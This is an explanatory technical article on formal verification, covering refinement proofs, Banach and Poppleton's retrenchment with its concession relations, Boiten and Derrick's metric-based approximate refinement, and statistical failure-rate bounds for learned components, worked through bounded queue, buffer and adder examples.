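# Retrenchment and approximate refinement for components that never strictly meet a specification

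## Specifications, refinement and components that fall short

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing programs and machines and proving statements about them. The work starts from a specification, a precise statement of which behaviours a component may show. A detailed description of a system (the concrete model) refines an idealised one (the abstract model) when the abstract model allows every behaviour of the concrete one. An engineer who proves refinement at each stage, from the specification down to the code, knows that the code does only what the specification allows.

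Many useful components fail this relation even when nobody has made a mistake. A computer's memory is finite, while a list in a specification may be unbounded. Digital arithmetic rounds numbers. A neural network trained on photographs classifies most of them correctly, but not all. Retrenchment, which the computer scientists Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton introduced in 1998, is a weakened form of refinement for models that strict refinement cannot connect. Approximate refinement is a common name for relations that accept a concrete model if it is within a stated distance or failure probability of its specification. Both depart from strict refinement and are hard to understand without it.

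### A store of numbers, described twice

A state is all the information a system holds at one moment. Kolano, Furia and colleagues (2010), in *Refinement and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, distinguish states by the values of the system's variables, which only a transition can change. An operation is something that a user or another component can call on the system to do, such as storing a number. A step is a single occurrence of an operation, defined by the state before it, the input, the output and the state after it. An operation is then the set of its possible steps. If several of these steps start from the same state with the same input, the model does not specify which one happens.

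*Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) uses a small example, a store for natural numbers with two operations, put and get. The abstract state is a multiset, in which a number may occur several times but has no position, and the concrete state is a sequence. Neither has a maximum size.

| | Abstract model (multiset M) | Concrete model (sequence S) |
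|---|---|---|
| Start | M is empty | S is empty |
| put, with input n | adds one copy of n to M | appends n at the end of S |
| get | removes any one number from M and outputs it | removes the first number of S and outputs it |

After puts of 5, 3 and 5, in that order, the sequence is [5, 3, 5] and the multiset contains one 3 and two 5s. A get on the sequence must then output 5, while a get on the multiset may output either 3 or 5.

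### The proof obligation

The two models have different kinds of state, so the engineer first has to define which concrete states represent which abstract ones. This is done with a predicate called the retrieve relation, written G(u, v), where u is an abstract state and v is a concrete state. Here G holds when the sequence contains the same numbers as the multiset, each the same number of times. Order does not matter, so [3, 5] and [5, 3] represent the same multiset.

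Refinement then comes down to two proof obligations, logical statements that the engineer must prove before the development step counts as valid. One concerns the start: every initial concrete state must represent some initial abstract state. The other concerns each operation. Take any related pair of states and any concrete step from the concrete one. There must be an abstract step of the same operation, with the same input i and output o, that ends in a state related to the new concrete state. In symbols, with primes for the states after the step:

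G(u, v) ∧ StepC(v, i, v′, o) ⇒ ∃ u′ · StepA(u, i, u′, o) ∧ G(u′, v′)

Each step the concrete model can take has a matching step in the abstract model. Computer scientists call this pattern forward simulation. Banach and colleagues also give a more general version, in which the two models' inputs and outputs may differ in form as long as stated relations link them.

The store meets these obligations. Both models start empty, so the starting obligation holds. For put, suppose S contains the numbers of M and the concrete model appends n. The abstract model adds n to M, so the sequence and the multiset still contain the same numbers, with the same number of copies of each. For get, suppose S begins with n and the concrete model outputs it. Since n is in the sequence, it is also in the multiset, and the abstract get can take it because it may take any number. Both models lose one copy of n, so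 G still holds.

The argument for get depends on the freedom in the abstract model, which other designs could also use. A stack, which returns the newest number first, would also refine the multiset. The sequence returns numbers in the order they arrived, which the multiset does not require. Banach and colleagues ask whether that order is a requirement. If it is, the multiset was an incomplete specification, and the refinement was one stage in writing the complete one.

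A concrete model with no steps at all would satisfy the obligation as it stands, because there would be nothing to match. *Formal Program Development with Approximations* (Boiten and Derrick, 2005) uses a definition with a second condition that rules out such a model by requiring the concrete operation to be possible wherever the abstract one is. The sequence also meets this condition, since put is always possible and get is possible whenever the store is not empty.

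### What the proof buys

For any run of the concrete model from an initial state v₀, the starting obligation supplies a related abstract initial state u₀. The operation obligation then gives an abstract step that matches the first concrete step and ends in some u₁ related to v₁. Because u₁ and v₁ are related, the same obligation applies to the next step. By induction, these proofs about single steps show that every concrete run, finite or infinite, has an abstract run of the same length with the same operations, inputs and outputs.

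So a property proved on the simple model also holds for its refinement. If every number that leaves the multiset must have entered it earlier, the same is true of the sequence, without a second proof. Kolano and colleagues build systems in layers so that they can prove one layer correctly implements the layer above without redoing the proofs inside each layer. Refinements also chain together, and an engineer can refine one part of a system while leaving the rest alone. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, rely on both facts. Their processor cores execute instructions out of order, while the specification describes them in order. They used intermediate models to prove a refinement that covers every program, every run length and any number of cores, but not the caches.

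Experience with seL4, an operating-system kernel, supports the theory. Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code behaves as specified "and nothing more". In over fifteen years of testing and deployment, they have found no functional defect in the verified code. They did find small defects in the proof's assumptions, such as those about the hardware and the compiler, and in the unverified code that starts the machine.

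For a long time, the main objection to refinement proofs was the work they required. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that seL4's 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of refinement proof, and that re-verifying the kernel after one later addition took around a person-year. AI is changing this. Donaldson reports that the ability to write formal proofs improved sharply with the leading models of late 2025. In Lee and Kang's project, language-model agents wrote most of the proofs, while the two researchers designed the specifications, the implementations and the invariants (properties that hold in every reachable state). Making proofs easier to write does not help, however, when the statement to be proved is false.

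### Four ways of falling short

The induction works only if every step has a match. After one unmatched step, the two states may no longer be related. If they are not, the premise of the obligation fails, and nothing can be concluded about the rest of the run.

A finite resource is the simplest reason a component falls short of its specification. Boiten and Derrick describe a buffer with 256 places that stays unchanged when someone inserts an item while it is full, whereas the unbounded buffer in the specification would have kept the item. The deviation is predictable because the engineer can write down exactly the states in which it occurs.

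Small numerical errors are harder to attribute to particular states. Suppose a program keeps a running total and rounds after each addition, with an error of at most δ. Equality is then useless as a retrieve relation. Loosening it to |u − v| ≤ ε also fails, because G must hold again after each step with the same ε, and two totals that differ by ε before a step may differ by ε + δ after it. Over k steps, two totals that began equal can come to differ by as much as kδ.

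Other components fail at random. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car's radar that sometimes overestimates distance, more often when the vehicle ahead has a narrower profile. The proof obligation covers every possible concrete step and contains no probabilities, so refinement fails whether the radar is wrong once in a million readings or once in two.

A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, adds a different difficulty because nobody can list its errors. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) separates known failure modes of AI agents, such as leaking access keys or deleting a database, from those that have not surfaced in testing. Developers can fix or plan for the known ones, but some of the others may stay hidden however long they watch the system in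 use. Chance may also play a different role than it does with the radar. Many trained networks always give the same output for the same input, so a network that misreads a certain image misreads it every time, and chance determines only whether that image turns up.

One could try weakening the specification until the component meets it. Boiten and Derrick illustrate the risk with a garbage collector, which frees memory a program can no longer reach. "Free every unreachable cell at once" is unrealistic, but "Periodically free some unreachable cells" is too weak, because a program that runs once a year and frees nothing satisfies it. Explicit numbers would fix the wording but make the specification less abstract, and the right numbers may become clear only late in the work. Even this fix is unavailable for a learned component, because the weaker specification would have to leave out exactly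 the inputs on which the component errs.

An engineer who keeps the original specification can record a deviation, measure its size, or bound its probability. Retrenchment records the deviation through an obligation that lets a step end either in related states or in some other outcome stated in advance. Distances between specifications measure its size. Recording suits a full buffer and measuring suits a rounding error, but neither is enough on its own for a network that misreads images. A list of permitted outcomes wide enough to cover every error the network might make would permit almost anything, and mistaking a lorry for open road would not be a small error under any useful measure. The remaining option is to bound the probability of such errors.

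### Statistical satisfaction

A component satisfies a specification statistically when it violates the specification with at most a stated probability, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, at a stated confidence. The definition has three parameters: the failure probability ε, the confidence c, and the operating distribution D, which is the distribution of inputs that the component meets in use. The claim about the component itself is

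Pr[the component violates the specification on x] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D,

and c describes the evidence for that claim. Vin and colleagues give an example from car safety, where a regulator might demand that a vehicle never come within x metres of the car in front in at least y% of cases, with z confidence. They apply the idea to contracts, pairs of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that holds under it. A procedure for checking one is sound, in their definition, if the lower bound it returns on the probability of success is correct with probability at least c. Confidence is thus a property of the procedure. At 95%, someone who ran a great many test campaigns would get a false bound from at most one in twenty. It does not follow that this particular component has a 95% chance of being good enough.

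The simplest evidence is a series of tests without a failure. Let p be the component's true failure probability. If the tests are independent and their inputs come from D, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, an engineer may conclude at 95% confidence that p, the probability of failure per test, is at most about 3/n. If p were larger, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty. Ten thousand clean tests support a bound of about 0.0003, and a bound of one in a billion would take about three billion tests. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

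Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to doctors who read or report complication rates of zero, for samples of more than 30 patients. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when to authorise an AI system, gives the rule's exact form, 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), for n trials without a failure and confidence level c. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.10 after 29 such trials, below 0.01 after 299 and below 0.001 after 2,995.

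A component can meet the bound and still be unlikely to pass every test. If its true failure probability is 0.00015, half the bound, it gets through 10,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. To handle any number of failures, Vin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method based on the number of successes. They also fix the number of tests in advance, since an engineer who keeps testing until the results look good cannot claim the stated confidence. Li and colleagues give a bound that stays valid whenever the developer chooses to stop, but it applies only to the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not seen before.

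The operating distribution is the hardest parameter to get right. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 clean tests used night-time images, but one image in five in service is taken at night. A hundred clean tests are compatible with a 3% failure rate at night, which would mean 0.6% overall, twenty times the bound that all 10,000 tests seemed to support. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a correction that sorts the test cases into classes and re-weights the results by how often each class should occur in use. The corrected estimate depends on the accuracy of the model of use, and the failure rate for a class with few tests remains uncertain whatever its weight.

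Refinement supports induction over runs of any length, whereas a bound on a component's failure rate gives a weaker guarantee as the run gets longer. If a component fails on at most 0.0003 of its inputs, summing the risk over 1,000 steps bounds the probability of any failure at 0.3, and after about 3,300 steps the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. This calculation also assumes that the inputs at every step follow the operating distribution. In a closed loop, where a component's outputs affect its later inputs, one error can lead to situations that the tests hardly sampled. What can an engineer still prove about a system that contains such a component?

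## A queue with ten places: how retrenchment records a deviation

Banach and Poppleton designed retrenchment for components whose deviations an engineer can predict exactly. They introduced it in 1998 as an extension of the B-Method, in which engineers refine an abstract model in stages until they can generate code from it. Their complaint about refinement concerned ordinary arithmetic.

Fraser and Banach, in *Mechanized Support for Retrenchment*, use two adders to show how refinement can fail. The abstract adder takes two natural numbers and returns their sum. The concrete adder returns the sum and the response TRUE if the sum is no larger than a bound, and otherwise returns 0 and the response FALSE. With a bound of 100, both adders agree that 60 + 30 is 90. For 60 + 70, the abstract adder returns 130 and the concrete one returns 0, so no abstract step matches the concrete one and refinement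 fails.

*Retrenchment* (Banach and Poppleton, 1999) uses the stricter kind of refinement, in which the concrete model must be able to take a step wherever the abstract one can. A concrete adder that has no step for adding 60 and 70 therefore fails to refine the abstract adder, just as one that returns 0 does.

An engineer could also write the bound into the abstract adder, which would take one line. Banach and Poppleton accept that this works for textbook examples. But industrial systems have many such limits, and an abstract model that contains all of them becomes too complicated to be of much use. Refinement then applies only to the last stages, close to the code, and most of the design stays informal.

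Banach and colleagues add some practical reasons for leaving the abstract model alone. The customer may have used it for certification and may not allow changes. A company that builds one product for two platforms, with room for ten items on one and twenty on the other, may find no single abstract model that both versions refine. Banach and colleagues also report from their own experience that people who work with refinement soon learn to leave out of the abstract model just those details that refinement can put back later, and eventually stop noticing that they do it. The abstract model is then partly based on the concrete one, although it is supposed to come first.

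### Where refinement breaks

Banach and colleagues take the store of numbers from the previous section, which is a multiset in the abstract model and a sequence in the concrete one, and limit the sequence to ten numbers. The designer then has to decide what `put` does when the queue is full.

The simplest choice is to give put no step when the queue is full. Every step the queue can take still has a match in the multiset, so the basic proof obligation holds. The stricter kind of refinement fails, because the multiset can always accept another number. The design is also unhelpful, since a caller with an eleventh number gets no response.

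Suppose instead that a full queue accepts the call and discards the number. After puts of 1 to 10, the queue and the multiset contain the same numbers. A put of 11 leaves the queue with ten numbers and the multiset with eleven, so the retrieve relation no longer holds.

Loosening the retrieve relation for full queues only moves the failure from the put to the next get. Suppose a queue of up to nine numbers still represents only the multiset with exactly the same contents, but a full queue represents any multiset that includes its ten numbers. The put of 11 now passes. On the next get, the queue outputs 1 and keeps the nine numbers from 2 to 10. The multiset can also output 1, but it keeps the ten numbers from 2 to 11. The get fails because a queue of nine numbers must have exactly the same contents as the multiset.

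An even looser relation, in which a queue of any length represents every multiset that includes its contents, does satisfy the basic obligation. But this relation is far too loose, because a store that discards every number it receives also satisfies the obligation. The queue still fails the stricter kind of refinement, because after eleven puts and ten gets it is empty while the multiset still contains the number 11, so the multiset can take a get step and the queue cannot.

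A better design would report what went wrong to the caller. Banach and colleagues add two states to the queue, Overflow and Underflow, and a reset operation that leads out of them.

| Operation | State before | Output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| put n | up to nine numbers | none | n added at the end |
| put n | ten numbers | FULL | Overflow |
| get | n at the front | n | n removed |
| get | empty queue | EMPTY | Underflow |
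| reset | Overflow or Underflow | OK | empty queue |

Neither put nor get has a step from Overflow or Underflow, so the caller must reset first.

No retrieve relation makes this queue a refinement of the multiset. Both models start empty, and the starting obligation requires the empty queue to represent the empty multiset. But a get on the empty queue outputs EMPTY, while the empty multiset has no get step, so refinement already fails in the initial state.

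### The retrenchment obligation

Retrenchment keeps the retrieve relation G and the starting obligation. It adds further relations for each operation and changes the operation obligation to

G(u, v) ∧ P(i, j, u, v) ∧ StepC(v, j, v′, p) ⇒ ∃ u′, o · StepA(u, i, u′, o) ∧ ((G(u′, v′) ∧ O(o, p)) ∨ C(u′, v′, o, p; i, j, u, v))

As before, u and v are the abstract and concrete states. The abstract model has input i and output o, and the concrete model has input j and output p. The letters differ because the two models may take different inputs and give different outputs.

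P, the within relation, is part of the premise, so the engineer's proof only has to cover states and inputs for which P holds. O, the output relation, defines how the two outputs correspond after a normal step. C, the concession, which the papers call the "concedes relation", describes what may be true after a step that does not end normally. C can refer to the states and inputs before the step as well as the results, so it can record when a deviation occurs and what follows from it.

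For any related pair of states, any inputs that satisfy P, and any concrete step from there, there must be an abstract step of the same operation after which either the states are related again and the outputs satisfy O, or the concession C holds. If P only requires equal inputs, O requires equal outputs, and C is false, this is the refinement obligation.

Banach and colleagues considered reversing the obligation, so that each abstract step would require a concrete one. They decided against it because some steps of the concrete model, which is the one engineers will build, could then go unexplained. In the version they chose, an engineer must account for every concrete step of a shared operation by excluding it through P, matching it exactly or describing it in C. In many practical cases P and C matter only in a few unusual states, and Banach and colleagues describe retrenchment in those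 cases as "like refinement except round the edges".

The refinement obligation is based on the independent idea that a user of the concrete model should never be able to tell that it is not the abstract one. The retrenchment obligation has no such basis. Banach and colleagues define retrenchment by the obligation itself and describe its form as a heuristic choice.

### Filling in put and get

For the queue, Banach and colleagues keep the original retrieve relation. Overflow and Underflow represent nothing. The other relations are as follows.

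| | put | get |
|---|---|---|
| Within relation P | i = j, and v is neither Overflow nor Underflow | v is neither Overflow nor Underflow, and is not empty |
| Output relation O | true, since a normal put has no output | o = p |
| Concession C | v has ten numbers, p = FULL, v′ = Overflow and u′ = u + {i} | false |

Reset exists only in the concrete model, so it has no obligation.

The proof for put has two cases. If the queue has at most nine numbers, both models add the new one and their states are related again. If it has ten, the multiset grows to eleven and the queue goes into Overflow. No multiset corresponds to Overflow, so G cannot hold. The concession holds instead because it describes this outcome, and without it the proof would fail in this case.

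Several parts of the table are redundant. For example, P does not need to exclude Overflow and Underflow because the premise already contains G, which is false in both. Banach and colleagues keep the extra clauses to give readers more information about the design.

The engineer could also handle the eleventh put by adding "v has at most nine numbers" to the within relation, P, and making the concession, C, false. The proof would then succeed, and the result would be a refinement under a condition, but the retrenchment would not describe what a full queue does. An engineer can therefore use P to leave a deviation out or C to describe it.

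For a get on an empty queue, the engineer has no such choice. The obligation requires an abstract step of the same operation even when the concession is used, and the empty multiset has no get step. A concession that is always true would not help, so the within relation must exclude the case. The output EMPTY therefore appears nowhere in the retrenchment, and a reader can learn of it only from the concrete model. Banach and colleagues warn that what a retrenchment leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

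The output relation O closes a gap in earlier versions of retrenchment, which had only P and C. Suppose a faulty get removes 5 from the front of the queue but outputs 7. The multiset can also remove a 5, so the states are related again and the earlier obligation is satisfied, even though the caller has received the wrong number. Adding "the outputs are equal" to the concession would not prevent this, because the obligation is "G or C" and G already holds. O is joined to G by an "and", so a normal step must satisfy both.

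A concession can cover successful operations as well as failures. The concrete adder keeps no state between calls, so Fraser and Banach use no retrieve relation for it, and the concession has to hold after every addition. Under their concession, the abstract and concrete results are equal when the response is TRUE, and the concrete result is 0 when the response is FALSE. The within relation requires the abstract and concrete additions to have the same two inputs.

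### Runs with holes in them

The induction that extends refinement to whole runs fails when a retrenchment step ends with the concession true and G false. It also fails if the next step does not satisfy the within relation or belongs to an operation that the abstract model lacks.

The following run contains both kinds of break.

| Operation | Queue afterwards | Multiset afterwards | What the retrenchment establishes |
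|---|---|---|---|
| put 1 to put 10 | [1, …, 10] | {1, …, 10} | states related after each step |
| put 11 | Overflow | {1, …, 11} | concession holds |
| reset | [] | no matching operation | nothing |
| put 12 | [12] | {12}, if the multiset starts again from empty | states related |

The matching resumes after the reset only if we discard the multiset of eleven numbers and start a new one. No operation of the abstract model leads from the old multiset to the new one, and Banach and colleagues compare the jump to quantum tunnelling. They left reset out of the abstract model to keep it small.

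The hole can also be on the concrete side. Suppose that after the eleventh put the multiset outputs 2 instead of starting again, which leaves it with ten numbers. A queue could hold those ten numbers, but the actual queue is in Overflow and has no step to such a state. Banach and Poppleton call a match with holes of this kind a punctured simulation.

The induction used for refinement still works between the steps that have no match. A reset leaves the queue empty, which represents the multiset's starting state. From there, every queue step matches a multiset step until the caller tries to put an item into a full queue or get one from an empty queue. A caller who alternates puts and gets, starting with a put, never does either, so for that caller the queue behaves exactly like a refinement of the multiset, for runs of any length.

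Other properties need an extra argument, which the engineer has to add by hand. For example, every number that leaves the queue must still have entered it earlier, because this holds in each stretch between resets and the queue starts each stretch empty. The queue does not guarantee that every number put in can eventually come out. Overflow has no sequence attached to it, so the ten stored numbers disappear together with the eleventh. The concession records this loss only indirectly, through the condition v′ = Overflow.

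In *Sharp Retrenchment, Modulated Refinement and Simulation*, Banach and Poppleton (1999) show that special cases of a variant of retrenchment, which has an extra condition in the conclusion, keep some of the properties that refinement has for runs. Banach and colleagues later judged such general restrictions to be of limited use, because these take no account of where two particular models agree. They expect engineers to reason about each system separately.

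This is a large loss for what may be a rare event. Banach and colleagues regret that logic has no "one tenth of a disjunction", meaning an "or" that would allow exceptions only to a small degree. With an ordinary "or", the obligation doesn't guarantee that a step ends in related states, and the general theorem about runs no longer holds, whether the concession covers one state in a million or nearly all of them. The formula does not measure how often the concession applies or how far apart the two models are when it does.

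*Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* (2023) places refinement and retrenchment in a graded framework, for systems that follow an idealised model closely at some times and depart far from it at others. Its test case is a control system that protects buildings during earthquakes. The input to this system is hard to predict, and its design has to go from continuous motion to digital arithmetic.

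### Can retrenchment relate any two systems?

If the within relation is false, the premise of the obligation is never true, so there is nothing to prove. If the concession is true, the engineer only has to show that the abstract model can take some step. Banach and colleagues call both cases trivial retrenchments. A chess program with commands named put and get would count as a retrenchment of the multiset, so knowing only that one model retrenches another may tell us little.

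One can write down a default retrenchment mechanically for any two models with a retrieve relation and shared operations. Its within relation holds for related states from which both models can take a step. Its concession describes every pair of steps that does not end in related states with corresponding outputs. The proof always succeeds because any two steps either match or appear in the concession.

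For put, the default concession is equivalent to the one in the table, because only puts on a full queue lack a match. For get, it is weaker. Take the queue [5, 3, 5], whose next output is 5. The multiset may output 3 instead, and the default concession includes this mismatched pair even though a matching step was available. Suppose a programming mistake makes the queue remove 5 but output 6. The default concession expands to cover the new mismatch, and the proof still succeeds. With the concession for get set to false, as in the table, the proof fails because the multiset contains no 6, and the engineer finds the mistake. A retrenchment can therefore catch errors if the engineer decides which deviations to allow before trying to prove that there are no others.

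Banach and colleagues answer the objection by saying that a retrenchment is an open design document, to be used as a "glass box". They say the supplier and the user should examine the differences between the two models and agree on them while still defining the system. At a minimum, the two parties should check which states and inputs each relation covers. Banach and colleagues compare retrenchment to natural language, where the possibility of babbling "does not detract from the usefulness of purposeful speech". They add that refinement needs judgement too, since a system made of two copies of the abstract model that always take the same steps together is a valid refinement that nobody would want.

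The comparison with refinement is only partly convincing. The doubled system wastes memory, but its user is still safe because the specification allows everything it does. A trivial retrenchment gives the user no assurance. Knowing that a program refines a specification is useful even to a customer who hasn't read the proof. If the program only retrenches the specification, the customer has to read the within relations and concessions and decide whether they are acceptable. This is easy for the queue, whose only concession fits on one line. It would be much harder for a system with hundreds of concessions, and the proof obligation does not determine which ones are tolerable.

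Déharbe, Gomes and Moreira (2009), in *Refining interfaces*, raise the same concern from outside the group that developed retrenchment. They write that its flexibility may be "too generous", since it can lead to implementations that do not conform to the original specification. They needed a counter to run on smart cards that lack the usual integer type. They represented each integer as a pair of shorter ones and added an adapter that converts between the two forms, which kept the whole development within refinement. Where such an adapter exists, it is the better choice because the customer keeps the full guarantee. But it depends on an exact conversion in both directions, and a queue with ten places cannot represent eleven arbitrary numbers exactly.

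### Fault trees and software tools

Safety engineers can also use a written record of deviations to build fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of basic faults that can cause a particular unwanted event. Drawing these by hand is slow and error-prone for large systems. In *Retrenchment, and the Generation of Fault Trees*, Banach and Bozzano show how to derive them from concessions. The abstract model describes the system when everything works, and the concrete model includes the faults that the engineers foresee. Each component's concession lists the ways it can deviate.

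Banach and Bozzano's main example is a small circuit of adders and fanouts. A fanout copies one input to two outputs. They examine the output x₁ + (x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Only the fanouts can fail, and each can have at most one of its two outputs stuck at 0 at a time. When both inputs are 1, the correct output is 3, and Banach and Bozzano ask how it could be 1 instead.

The method works backwards from the output. The final adder receives x₁ and the inner sum, and for a result of 1, one of these must arrive as 1 and the other as 0. If the inner sum arrives as 0, there are two possible explanations:

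- The copy of the inner sum that goes to the final adder is stuck at 0. This single fault is enough.
- The copies of x₁ and x₂ that go to the inner adder are both stuck at 0.

If x₁ arrives at the final adder as 0, its copy there is stuck, and the inner sum must be 1 instead of 2. The inner copy of x₁ can't also be stuck, because both copies come from the same fanout, which can have only one fault. The copy of x₂ that goes to the inner adder must therefore be stuck. This gives the fault tree three branches, one with a single fault and two with a pair of faults.

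Banach and Bozzano then add time to the model, with a delay of one tick in each fanout. The combination they had ruled out becomes possible, because the fanout for x₁ can have one output stuck at one tick and the other at the next. This causes a brief wrong output that has no explanation in the model without time.

The number of cases grows quickly. When a component with n possible deviations feeds one with m, there are mn + m + n combinations, since either component may deviate alone or both together. Banach and Bozzano reduce the work by discarding redundant branches while building the tree, but they had not yet tested the method experimentally. The tree also contains only the faults the engineers put into the model.

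Fraser and Banach thought that few people would use retrenchment without software to generate and check its proof obligations. They first extended the B-Toolkit, an existing set of programs for the B-Method, but had limited success because its structure and proof assistant made the new obligations hard to add. They then planned a separate tool for studying models and the relations between them, which would produce proof obligations in several formats so that engineers could use different theorem provers. *Configurable Proof Obligations in the Frog Toolkit* (Fraser and Banach, 2007) presented this tool, which became known as Frog. According to Déharbe and colleagues, Frog initially used the Z notation for its models and generated obligations for the Isabelle theorem prover.

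In 2009, Déharbe and colleagues reported that few people had adopted retrenchment, that its tools were less mature than those for refinement, and that no commercial tool for the B-Method supported it. Language-model agents like those that wrote most of Lee and Kang's processor proofs could now do much of the proving, but an engineer would still have to choose the concessions.

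## A finite buffer as an approximation of an infinite one

A retrenchment describes a deviation but does not measure it. In 2005, Boiten and Derrick proposed a method that measures how far a realistic specification is from an ideal one and confines departures from the ideal to clearly marked steps. Their main example is the buffer that silently ignores any item inserted when it is full. The buffer is a queue with insert and remove operations, and its ideal version has unlimited room.

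No finite buffer refines the ideal one, but a larger buffer can run longer before it loses an item. Boiten and Derrick therefore treat the whole sequence of buffers, with 1, 2, 3 and more places, as equivalent to its limit, the unlimited buffer. An engineer can then develop the sequence as if it were one specification and choose the size later.

### Four kinds of step

The method has four kinds of step, and the buffer goes through all of them.

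| Step | What the engineer does | Result for the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a sequence | replaces a specification with a sequence that has it as its limit | buffers with 1, 2, 3, … places |
| Replace a sequence | switches to another sequence whose limit is the same or refines the old one | buffers with 2, 4, 6, … places |
| Refine each member | applies ordinary refinement to every member in the same way | for each n, two buffers with n places, where the first feeds the second |
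| Compromise | picks one member of the sequence | n = 256 |

The product consists of two 256-place buffers, so it has room for 512 items. Introducing or replacing a sequence is always a correct step because of how Boiten and Derrick define the meaning of a sequence. The compromise usually breaks correctness, so they make it a central part of the documentation.

Their other example is an adder that keeps a running total. The ideal adder accepts any natural number. The engineer replaces it with a sequence of adders, the nth of which works only if the new total is below n. The engineer then refines each of these to an adder that wraps around when the total gets too large, as machine integers do, and finally sets n to the largest integer that the machine can store. The finished program does not implement the original specification, but the record shows which step introduced the difference.

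Until the compromise, n is a parameter. It can stay a parameter through every step down to the code, where it becomes a constant that the engineer sets after measuring the program in use. A company that needs ten places on one platform and twenty on another can share all the work done before n is set.

### Two ways to measure the distance

Whether a sequence has a limit depends on what counts as close. A metric is a function d that gives a distance for every pair of specifications and meets these conditions:

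- d(A, B) is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when A and B are equivalent, meaning that each refines the other.
- d(A, B) = d(B, A).
- d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

The last condition, the triangle inequality, lets an engineer add up errors. If a design is within 0.01 of the ideal and the product is within 0.02 of the design, the product is within 0.03 of the ideal. A sequence converges to a specification S if, for every ε > 0, all its members from some point on are within ε of S.

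Under Boiten and Derrick's program-length metric, two specifications are close if only long programs can distinguish them. A program is a sequence of operations that begins with initialisation. If the shortest program that distinguishes them has length k, counting the initialisation, their distance is 2^−k.

To distinguish a buffer with n places from an infinite one, a program has to insert n + 1 items. The finite buffer ignores the last item, but the next n removes still return the right items, and only the one after that fails. With the initialisation, this makes 2n + 3 operations, so the buffer's distance from the infinite one is 2^−(2n+3). For ten places the distance is about one in eight million, and each extra place divides it by four, so the sequence of finite buffers converges to the infinite one. A stack with n places returns the newest item first, so a single remove exposes the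 loss sooner, but the sequence of stacks also converges.

The adders do not converge. Boiten and Derrick give them an operation that outputs the total, since otherwise no program could reveal a difference. Three operations are then enough to distinguish any bounded adder from the ideal: initialise, add a number above the bound, and output the total. The distance from the ideal is therefore 2^−3, or 1/8, for every n. Each adder in the sequence refines the one before it, but none is closer to the ideal, because the metric counts operations and ignores the size of their inputs.

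Their input/output metric counts values instead. For each operation, it takes the fraction of input values with which the operation can go wrong in some state, and adds a similar fraction for outputs. The distance between two specifications is the largest sum for any operation.

Suppose that before each addition the total and the new number are both between 0 and 100. An adder with a bound of 151 is safe with the inputs 0 to 50, whatever the total. The other 50 of the 101 possible inputs can push the total to 151 or more, so the distance is 50/101, or about 0.5. With a bound of 201 or higher, every input is safe and the distance is 0. The adders converge here only because the total has an upper limit. If the total could be any natural number, every input would fail for some large enough total, and the distance would stay at 1.

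The buffer has this problem. An insert fails when the buffer is full, whatever the item, so no input is safe however many places the buffer has.

| | Program-length metric | Input/output metric |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer with n places | 2^−(2n+3), converges | 1 for every n |
| Adder with bound n | 1/8 for every n | reaches 0 if the types are bounded |

Boiten and Derrick conclude that the right metric depends on the application. An engineer may replace a specification with a sequence only if the sequence converges to it, so the program-length metric permits the buffer's development and rules out the adder's at the first step. When the adder's types are bounded, the input/output metric permits the adder's development and rules out the buffer's. Calling a component "approximately correct" therefore means little until one knows the metric, and an engineer who chooses the metric after seeing the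 component can often find one that makes the component look good.

### A distance that depends on use

Both metrics ignore how often people run the programs that expose a difference. Boiten and Derrick describe the program-length metric as a worst-case analysis, useful for safety, and suggest another metric for other purposes. It starts from a probability distribution π over all finite programs, where π(p) is the probability that program p occurs in use. The distance is then

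d_π(A, C) = the sum of π(p) over all programs p on which A and C behave differently.

The distance d_π(A, B) is the probability that a randomly drawn program exposes a difference between A and B. The triangle inequality holds because if A and C behave differently on some program, B cannot agree with both, so that program also counts towards d_π(A, B) or d_π(B, C).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a printer's job buffer has ten places and its users only ever run three programs.

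| Program | Exposes a difference? | Probability in a small office | Probability in a busy print shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inserts, then 5 removes | no | 0.949 | 0.2 |
| 12 inserts, then 5 removes | no | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| 12 inserts, then 12 removes | yes | 0.001 | 0.7 |

The same buffer is at distance 0.001 from the unlimited buffer in the office and 0.7 in the print shop, although its program-length distance is 2^−23 in both places. The buffer also loses two jobs in the program with 12 inserts and 5 removes, but this adds nothing to the distance because the program stops before a remove could reveal the loss.

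These three programs could not distinguish a buffer with twelve places from an unlimited one. The distance between the two buffers would be 0 even though they are not equivalent, which a metric does not allow. Boiten and Derrick exclude such cases by requiring that, whenever two of the specifications under comparison are not equivalent, π gives a positive probability to at least one program that distinguishes them.

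Tests of a learned component on inputs from its operating distribution estimate this quantity. If each input is a whole program and the specification allows only one result for each, the failure probability is d_π, and the 3/n rule bounds this distance. If a supplier tested the buffer with the office's programs and sold it to the print shop, the tests would not bound the distance for the print shop's programs.

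The match is less exact for a specification that leaves choices open. The unbounded queue refines the multiset perfectly, but d_π between them can be positive because the multiset may return numbers in orders that the queue never produces. Tests that count only violations avoid this problem, which arises because a metric must be symmetric and refinement is not.

A closed loop between the users and the buffer causes a different problem. Users whose print jobs disappear may send them again, so the programs they run depend on the buffer. The distribution π is supposed to describe those programs whichever buffer people have, but a π measured with one buffer may be wrong for another.

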